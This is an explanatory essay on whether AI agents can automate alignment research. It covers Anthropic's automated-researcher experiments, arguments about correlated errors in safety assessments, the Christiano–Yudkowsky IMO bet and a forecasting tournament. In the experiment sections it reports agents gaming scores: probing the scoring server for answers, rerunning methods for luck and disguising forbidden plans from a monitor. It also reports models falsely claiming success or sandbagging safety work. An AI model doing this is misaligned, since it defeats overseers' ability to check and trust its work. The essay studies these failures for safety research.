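
(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. With a teacher that is right 60% of the time and a ceiling of 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

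Each agent had its own workspace, where it could write code, train models and send predictions to a remote scoring server. The agents shared their findings on a forum. Wen and colleagues gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training examples. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. Prescribing a fixed workflow also made their results worse. Agents that could organise their own work tested an idea in small experiments before committing to a full training run.

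One of the stranger methods scored 0.75. It used the strong model's internal representations of the training examples to favour those whose label matched the labels of their nearest neighbours. A label that differs from nearly all its neighbours is probably a mistake by the teacher. Wen and colleagues call this idea alien, but they could still follow it. They spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken, which supports the optimists' answer on checking, at least for work of this kind.

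The methods only partly transferred to other tasks. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that had worked on chat answers to judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems, retuning only the settings. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which are poor for code. In the unsuccessful trial on a full-scale Claude model, the gain was only half a point. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in that trial as the agents' most effective, but the full account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the agents' best work.

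The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the programming task, agents worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models tended to be correct, or ran the code to see whether it worked. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues disqualified the cheats they found and patched the environment, but the agents found new ways to cheat.

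Researchers usually test for such shortcuts by trying a method on harder problems or on data from another source, but some of the shortcuts on mathematics and code worked there too. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so the score of 0.97 partly reflects tuning to the test. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence that the agents had found something real.

### Ten alignment failures

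The August experiment moved from a stand-in for a future problem to faults that current models have. It had a forerunner in March, when Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered ten failures, among them sycophancy, deception, power seeking, invented facts, and obeying harmful requests that come in a disguise. The agents worked on one failure at a time:

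1. Four agents survey the published research and write down how to reproduce each known method.
2. Five research agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, searches the web and chooses a method.
3. The agent writes a short paper about its method before it has any results, so that it cannot invent a justification afterwards.
4. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
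5. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scores the model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.
6. The agents choose their next methods, and continue for up to 48 hours or until they stop improving.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. They combined these shares using a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), so an agent had to make progress on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

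The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. To check whether the methods worked only on the benchmarks the agents had practised on, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark per failure. For deception, the agents practised on a benchmark that pressures a model to say things it knows to be false, and the held-out benchmark gave it other incentives to deceive. For all ten failures, models trained with the top method did better than the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The agents had practised on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

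Chen and colleagues also tested the models with automated audits using Petri, a tool that invented new scenarios for each failure. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every case. This is the cleanest of the three tests, because Chen and colleagues had used one of the others, the held-out benchmarks, to choose which methods to test further. The improvement did not generalise when agents practised on only one benchmark.

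The check for side effects could detect only large losses of capability, although Anthropic's summary reports that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and rejected a method if it did clearly worse than the untrained model on any of them. With a few hundred questions per test, they could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction following got worse for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

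Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model try to align a stronger one, as bootstrapping requires. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

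This is the closest anyone has come to running a round of the loop, but it was an easy round. The two models score almost the same on an index of general capability, 156 and 158, and the 65% comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement survives further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Hubinger worries most about what such training does to a model's goals.

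### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to design a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to get ahead.

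The humans could not see a score and try again, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates that figure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but researchers might have found the faults in their ideas if they had been able to run them once. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which humans choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and humans refine them.

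For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Human ideas did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea, which the agents were told to implement faithfully and then improve or abandon. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference, although varied starting points had helped a great deal in April.

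But every agent in the August experiment began by reading a survey of human research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. So the experiment shows that the agents didn't need a few hours of advice from a specialist, but not that they could do without specialists' published work. This matters for the dispute about insight, since pessimists think the ideas needed for superintelligence are not in the literature yet.

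### How the August agents cheated

After each run, Claude Opus 4.8 searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some of them fell into more than one category:

- In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10 cases, an agent made training data that imitated the format of the benchmark.
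- In 8 cases, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor.

None of these methods became a reported result. Only one ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it got there through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

The low rate is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Much of the evidence also comes from the agents' written reasoning, and Pachocki expects such reasoning to become less informative. Opus 4.8 powered both the research agents and the monitor, so the agents could cheat in ways that neither they nor the monitor would recognise as cheating.

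### How honest agents could produce a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues assume that no agent is scheming. Their argument then goes like this:

1. Nobody can safely measure whether a powerful agent is aligned by deploying it where it could do serious harm and watching what happens. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the agent.
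2. They have to combine many such results into one probability. The results rest on shared assumptions and methods, so they may all be wrong together.
3. People make systematic mistakes in both kinds of judgement. Agents that learn from human feedback will make mistakes too, and human reviewers are unlikely to notice them.
4. In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. In alignment, developers may deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the mistake.
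5. Developers could therefore follow the plan in good faith, receive a convincing assessment that the next agent is safe, and be wrong.

Step 3 holds only if reviewers' mistakes are systematic, meaning they tend to go in the same direction. If the mistakes were random, adding reviewers would solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues support the step with cases from the history of science in which whole fields rejected good ideas or pursued bad ones. These cases show that shared misjudgement happens, but not how often it would happen in alignment research.

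The argument would apply even if humans did all the work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation makes the problem worse, and give five reasons why machine errors may be harder to catch. The Anthropic experiments provide some evidence on most of these reasons.

The most important reason is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Human researchers also want to impress reviewers, but they haven't gone through millions of training updates that reward it. Neither experiment tested this effect, because a program scored the results.

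AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers do not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model being tested. The unexpected cheats in April fit this description. But the researchers found them, and reviewers who have seen such a mistake can look for it next time.

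Agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots, and the August agents did converge on similar methods. They also produced more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues had them write short papers. Reviewers miss more when they are rushed, and the parts of a larger body of evidence can be connected in more complicated ways that are harder to notice.

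Finally, aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. Neither experiment has shown any sign of this yet. Wen and colleagues could understand everything their agents proposed, but they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually propose ideas that are hard to verify.

Current models make errors on difficult work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes sloppy and oversold work on tasks that are hard to check, though it notes that its author's way of using AI systems probably makes these problems more common and more visible. These cases show that models tend to present bad work as good, but they include only errors that somebody caught, so we can't tell from them how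 many were missed.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Suppose Agent N produces ten studies that each conclude Agent N+1 is not scheming, and each study has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, and a developer could reasonably feel safe.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that makes them all wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is then at least 5%, about 500 million times higher than before.

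The difference appears only when the developer combines the studies. Someone who checks them one at a time will not see it, because each study can still have a 10% chance of being wrong. The shared assumption accounts for 5%, and in the remaining 95% of cases there is about a 5.3% chance of some other error (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10).

| Number of studies | Chance that all are wrong, if errors are independent | Chance that all are wrong, with a 5% chance of a shared fatal assumption |
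|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |

After the third study, further studies of the same kind achieve almost nothing. Investigating the assumption itself would be far more useful. If that reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 5% to 1%, the chance that all ten studies are wrong would also fall to about 1%.

If all ten studies are wrong, they give the developer no reason to think that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. They don't show that it is scheming either, so the developer is left with whatever was reasonable to believe before reading them.

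In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers might all assume that a model behaves according to a character it learned to play during training. If that theory is wrong for Agent N+1, all ten papers fail together. An assumption can also stop being true from one generation to the next. Studies of earlier agents may have reasonably ignored the possibility that a model manipulates its own training, because those agents could not do it. Once an agent can, all of these studies become unreliable at the same time.

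Developers could ask an agent to pick out a few key studies, which would be easier to combine, but then they would have to trust the agent's choice. They could also diagram which results depend on which assumptions and calculate the overall probability from the diagram. Safety engineers already use this technique, but it works only for dependencies that somebody has noticed.

The 5% in the example is only illustrative. Human researchers share assumptions too, as the physicists did about the aether. Nobody has measured how much larger the figure is for a workforce of copies of one model, which is what matters for bootstrapping.

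### What optimists and pessimists should conclude

Both sides can accept every result of the two experiments, because the agents did what Carlsmith calls work with a measurable score, and Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with judgements that have no such score.

Optimists can reasonably conclude that agents are ready for much of the scored work. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes similar evidence from outside Anthropic. A researcher left Claude overnight to improve sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. By morning, Claude had raised the score on a benchmark from 0.88 to 0.95, and a day later, with occasional human input, the score reached 0.97. Claude had found an algorithm in a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of. Pessimists who expected agents to find only tricks that fail outside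 their own benchmarks should now be less confident.

The experiments should change hardly anyone's mind about unscored work. Agents could well have achieved these scores whether or not they can be trusted to judge a body of safety evidence. Optimists should not treat the scores as an answer to Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument is about unscored work, and pessimists cannot use that argument to dismiss the scores.

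Wen and colleagues propose that if agents found a general method by which weak supervisors can train strong models, people could use it to train agents on tasks that humans judge badly, such as deciding which research projects are worth doing. Mistakes in the human judgements would then matter less, as the weak teacher's mistakes did in the experiment. But the method would have to be very general, and the April methods lost much of their effect when moved from chat to code. It would also have to work when the supervisor's mistakes are systematic and nobody has the correct labels to check the result against. Optimists can pursue the proposal as a research programme, but it is not yet a reason for pessimists to change their minds.

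Scored tasks also require some judgement, such as deciding how large a side effect is acceptable. Anyone who relied on the August capability check without reading the appendix could have missed a 10-point drop in instruction following. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about automated testing, where an agent decides which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them.

### Replies to the argument

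Chen and colleagues respond to Bowkis and colleagues mainly by limiting their own claim. They say that their task is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made the stronger claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines this. In the later version, Chen and colleagues drop "reliably" from the title, add "well-characterized", and thank Bowkis for feedback. They also say that their results may not generalise to research that is hard to supervise.

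They also describe problems that would remain even if the method worked perfectly. Some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability. For the missing benchmarks, they suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation will have. Developers could test this predictor on past generations, whose failures are already known.

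Pfau, who co-wrote the May paper, had made part of its argument in January, in his exchange with Leike. Leike answered that people would keep checking the important results. That is reasonable for the early rounds, but it does not address later rounds, in which agents produce more than people can read, or errors that people tend to overlook. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers need agents that do hard-to-supervise work well the first time, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to train them. They do not claim that agents will inevitably make errors that people tend to overlook.

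Training on easier tasks might help, for example if an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests also becomes good at designing new ones. But nobody can confirm that improvement without a way to judge the new tests. People could instead break a hard judgement into easier ones, perhaps by having two agents debate and a human decide the point they disagree on. Some of the smaller judgements would still be difficult, and existing methods do not include a way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

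### Benchmarks of safety research

There is no broad, widely used benchmark of how well AI systems do safety research. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls for one and contrasts the lack of one with the attention given to capabilities research. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can develop AI systems, from the first stage of training to running the computer clusters. Claude Opus 5.5 matches or beats every human baseline on the benchmark's six tasks.

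The benchmarks for safety research are narrower. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the models do not reveal when asked. An agent has to find each model's hidden behaviour, and its success varies greatly with how the researchers trained the behaviour in. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an agent searches more than 131,000 candidates for the part of a model's internal activity that corresponds to a given concept, and the benchmark compares its choice with an expert's.

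A broader benchmark could show which safety tasks people can delegate to which models, and would give companies a reason to compete on those tasks. It might also reveal a model that deliberately underperforms on safety research. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this. Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that agents are honest, but this case suggests that assumption may not hold either.

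Such a benchmark would mostly provide more of the same kind of evidence as the Anthropic experiments. As frmsaul acknowledges, people would still have to decide which measures are worth improving, and some questions are hard to score, including whether a safety technique will keep working in smarter models.

### An experiment on unscored tasks

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study hard-to-supervise work and still have an answer to check against. Researchers can use tasks that experts judge well and non-experts judge badly, and have the non-experts stand in for humans supervising a superior system. They can also use research questions that people settled after the agent's training data ends, much as in Clymer's test with withheld results.

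An experiment of the second kind would bear directly on the dispute. Researchers could collect the notes, code and early results of several hundred finished projects and remove the conclusions. Agents and separate teams of human experts would each assess what the evidence shows and how likely they are to be right. Reviewers who do not know the outcome would then try to find the errors. Three measurements would matter:

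- How well calibrated the agents are, compared with the humans.
- What share of the agents' errors the reviewers catch, compared with the humans' errors.
- How often two agents are wrong about the same project, compared with two human teams.

The last of these would measure correlated error. If each assessor is wrong on 10% of the projects and the errors are independent, two of them will both be wrong on about 1%. If they always make the same errors, both will be wrong on 10%. If pairs of human teams were both wrong on 3% of the projects and pairs of agents on 8%, Bowkis and colleagues would have good evidence for one of their main claims, and developers would know that agreement among ten agents is little more evidence than the judgment of one. If the figure for agents were also 3%, and reviewers caught agents' errors as often as humans', pessimists would have a much weaker case for thinking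 that automation makes undetected errors worse. Some projects are harder than others for everyone, so even unrelated assessors' errors would overlap somewhat, and the comparison with humans therefore matters more than the comparison with 1%.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose a test that could serve as a crux, in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them. In another proposed test, agents would forecast sets of related events, which would show whether they can combine correlated evidence correctly.

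All these tests need questions that people have already answered, so pessimists could accept a good result and still doubt that it applies to a system much smarter than its reviewers.

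## The Christiano–Yudkowsky debates and their bet

People who disagree about the future can also test their views by predicting events. Between September and November 2021, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in writing about how AI progress would unfold, and looked for a near-term event on which their predictions differed. Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and others joined in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the chat logs almost unedited.

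### Gradual or sudden progress

Ngo and Yudkowsky began by discussing how hard alignment is, but soon turned to "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano expected a soft takeoff. He thought developers already had essentially the right technology in systems like GPT-3 and would scale it up over decades, with steadily growing effects. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff. He thought that nobody yet knew how to build general AI, that it would probably arrive unexpectedly, and that it would soon afterwards be able to save or destroy the world.

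In a 2018 essay, Christiano had predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. In their discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

Bootstrapping needs small steps between generations and enough time to do alignment research at each one. A soft takeoff could provide both for years. In a hard takeoff, Agent N may be too weak to help with that research, and Agent N+1 may be too dangerous to trust.

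Yudkowsky granted that a weaker version of a technology nearly always comes first, but he doubted that it comes much earlier. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself might precede one that is great at it by a month, or an hour. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, where a slight change in the average number of new neutrons each neutron releases can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. Starting with a million neutrons, an average of 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 rounds, while an average of 1.001 produces about 22 billion.

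They also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Humans can do far more than chimpanzees with a fairly similar brain. Christiano thought this was weak evidence about AI, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every AI system as useful as possible. Yudkowsky answered that the jump still proves that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities, whatever the design was selected for.

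Another of Yudkowsky's arguments bears on whether alignment carries over between generations. An AI that could hide 95% of what it did would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught. A slightly more capable AI that could hide everything would misbehave. Behaviour would change suddenly even though abilities had grown smoothly, so the operators could have learned very little from the earlier model's good record.

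### Looking for something to bet on

In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the significance of a new result from EfficientZero, an AI system that learns Atari video games. It had reached good scores after the equivalent of about two hours of play. By one outside estimate, the earlier system it built on would have needed about four times as much. Yudkowsky thought that this, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano guessed that researchers had cut the amount of play needed by factors of about four, two and four in successive years, so another fourfold jump was not shocking. Few people were competing on this benchmark, and nobody could make much money from it.

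Yudkowsky replied that the research leading to general AI might be just as neglected. Christiano agreed that his view depended on transformative AI coming out of a crowded field, with more people and money than language models had in 2021. Clever insights that produced big applications in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge it. For example, he would have been surprised if the Atari methods had turned out to be the missing ingredient for robotics.

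That was a real crux, but it might take many years to get an answer, and they wanted something sooner. Several things made this hard:

- **They misjudged each other's predictions.** Yudkowsky named events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as companies spending $10 trillion on training a single model. Christiano did not expect that either, at least not until people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI.
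- **They described the future differently.** Christiano wanted probabilities for measurable quantities. Yudkowsky found few interesting events on which he could go above 75%, because he thought the future was too hard to predict, and he complained that Christiano gave too few concrete examples.
- **Some bets could not pay out in time.** In the discussion below *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put more than 25% on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

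They settled on mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary school students, who get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Christiano at first thought a gold medal for AI by 2025 was out of reach and gave it a probability of less than 4%. He then went through ten past contests and judged that a very impressive theorem-proving program might have had a chance in six of them. Within the week he had doubled his estimate. Yudkowsky, who had seen that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8%, said his own probability was at least twice that.

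### The terms

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022) set out the terms of the bet, in which the two staked their credibility. They bet on whether an "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked the sixth.

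Christiano wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. These are conditional forecasts, so they also imply what he should have believed if no AI won gold. Using his 8%:

(30% − 0.08 × 50%) ÷ 0.92 ≈ 28%

He already expected a failure, so it would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff by only about two points. He added that he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems.

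He said the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was not a good test of whether progress is gradual in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He thought other questions would have been better tests, but he and Yudkowsky could not find one they disagreed on.

The terms left the deadline ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that July's contest. Christiano later explained on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* how he would judge the result. He would give no partial credit, and he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report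 the best.

### The 2025 Olympiad

The market stood at 45% shortly before the contest. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (covered in the next section) had also given the event low odds in 2022. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the threshold for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had entered officially and that the IMO certified its result. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. The market jumped to 93% and later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

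Yudkowsky's side had won, but neither model solved problem six. By Christiano's rule that was the hardest problem of 2025, so his more confident prediction held up that year. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, therefore thought the outcome was not very clear-cut. Christiano had expected a gold medal to move his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 to 40%, and Mowshowitz noted that many people's estimates were by then far higher. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results like these depend heavily on how much time, computing power and help the system gets. He declined to comment on any result if the company had not disclosed its method in advance.

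Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the contest happened to be a poor test. On a difficulty scale kept by the coach of the US team, the five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. In May, a version of Google's Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30. Epoch AI concluded that the models had become more reliable but had not shown a new kind of ability. Its evidence for reliability was that they wrote five complete proofs with one submission each. With an average set of problems, the same models might have missed gold and Christiano might have won the bet.

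Even so, bad luck does not fully explain Christiano's error. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem-proving program would win in a year with a low threshold. Instead, general-purpose language models won in a year when they had to solve five problems. Before the contest, he had written that public progress in mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also thought that he had overestimated the difficulty because he knew the field as a former contestant, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the Christiano forecast that Yudkowsky most disagreed with.

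It is less clear which theory of takeoff the result favours. One OpenAI researcher said the win surprised many researchers there, which fits Yudkowsky's view that advances are hard to predict. But a Google system had scored 28 points the year before, though it took longer than the contest allows. One mathematician pointed out that models able to solve 90-minute problems had arrived about when METR's measurements suggested they would. Someone following only that trend could see the gold medal as another step in gradual progress. The bet was only about when the medal would be won, and fast but smooth progress would also have produced it in time.

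### How much the result should change anyone's trust

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the bet's outcome favors one forecaster over the other. It is the probability one man gave to that outcome divided by the probability the other gave. If the figures are exactly 16% and 8%, the ratio for a gold medal is 2.

| Result | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Likelihood ratio | An observer who began with equal trust |
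|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | 2 in Yudkowsky's favour | 67% Yudkowsky, 33% Christiano |
| No AI wins gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 in Christiano's favour | 48% Yudkowsky, 52% Christiano |

Someone who initially trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky should now trust him only twice as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano called this one bit of credit for Yudkowsky, and calculated that he himself would have earned about an eighth of a bit if no AI had won gold. The possible gains were unequal because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely.

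The factor of two applies only to their forecasts on this question. A commenter on Christiano's post thought observers should change their general trust in the two men by a factor of about 1.05, because neither had put much work into the question. Christiano agreed that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be unreasonable as general advice. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the 16% and 8% follow from the two men's theories of AI, and that otherwise both theories imply 12%. The likelihood ratio for the theories is then 12.4% ÷ 11.6%, or about 1.07.

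Some people who didn't share Yudkowsky's theory had also expected a gold medal. One commenter took his side of the bet for different reasons, and believed that most deep learning researchers would have put the probability above 16%. This made Christiano uneasy about the bet from the start. He would have preferred one in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion, because a win would then have been stronger evidence about the distinctive parts of Yudkowsky's view.

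An observer would have learned more from several bets, which is why Christiano had wanted a larger set. With eight independent bets at the same odds, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of about 2.1 if none of the events happened. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of only 1.06.

The effect on bootstrapping is weaker still. Someone might give the plan a 60% chance of working in a soft takeoff and a 20% chance in a hard one. If their probability of a hard takeoff rose from 30% to 50%, the full change Christiano had described, their confidence in the plan would fall from 48% to 40%. The pace of progress would affect Soares's view even less, because he thinks any system able to solve the hard parts of alignment is already too dangerous to trust.

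### Double crux

A bet requires two people to disagree about an event, but the event need not matter much to either of them. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a conversation technique that starts from what matters to them. In a double crux, each person looks for a claim that would change both their minds:

1. They state their disagreement as precisely as they can.
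2. Each lists their own cruxes.
3. They look for a crux that appears on both lists and on which they disagree.
4. They investigate that claim instead of the original one, and repeat the process if it is still too broad.

An optimist and a pessimist about bootstrapping might find that their disagreement depends on how much time will pass between the first AI systems that can do a month of alignment research alone and the first that could escape human control. The optimist expects three years, the pessimist expects two weeks, and each would change their mind about the plan if the other's estimate were right. They can then argue about the length of that gap, a narrower question that measurements could help answer.

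The published support for double crux comes mostly from people who teach or use it, not from controlled trials comparing it with ordinary discussion. Such a trial could randomly assign pairs of people who disagree to use either method. It would need questions with known answers, since two people can come to agree on something false.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were not formally using the technique, but they ran into its main difficulty when they failed to find a single claim that would settle the matter for both. Christiano would have changed his mind if a neglected field had produced a major application of AI, whereas Yudkowsky counted very fast economic growth before superintelligence arrived as a sign in Christiano's favour.

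## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad bet compared two forecasters on a single question. The much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began in June 2022, four months after Christiano published the bet's terms, and ran until the end of October. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, recruited 169 people and paid them both for accurate forecasts about threats to humanity and for reasons that other participants found useful. The tournament shows what happened when people who disagreed about AI had months to argue and some money at stake, though it had no question on bootstrapping.

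### Who took part and what they did

Eighty-nine participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions such as who would win a foreign election. The other 80 were experts, 32 of them on AI and the rest on nuclear, biological or climate risks or on existential risk in general. (A summary of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the two totals the other way round, but its own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the question on AI extinction.)

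The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its final revisions.

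Participants also had to explain their forecasts in writing. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its preparation in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview by Rodriguez and Harris. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Participants forecast these outcomes for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each answered a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions.

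### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can score yet

For events up to 2030, the organisers could wait and use an ordinary scoring rule. A good rule makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p*, reports *r*, and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between the report and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The expected penalty is

(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

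The second term does not depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.25.

The organisers used reciprocal scoring because they could not reward people in 2022 for the accuracy of forecasts about 2100, or reward anyone after human extinction. Participants gave their own forecasts for the later years and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The participants whose predictions came closest to those groups' actual forecasts scored highest.

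*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had proposed the method for questions whose answers can't be checked. In that version, two separate groups of forecasters with good records try to predict each other's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to research a question carefully and get close to the truth should do the same, because their best guess at the truth is then also their best guess at the other group's answer.

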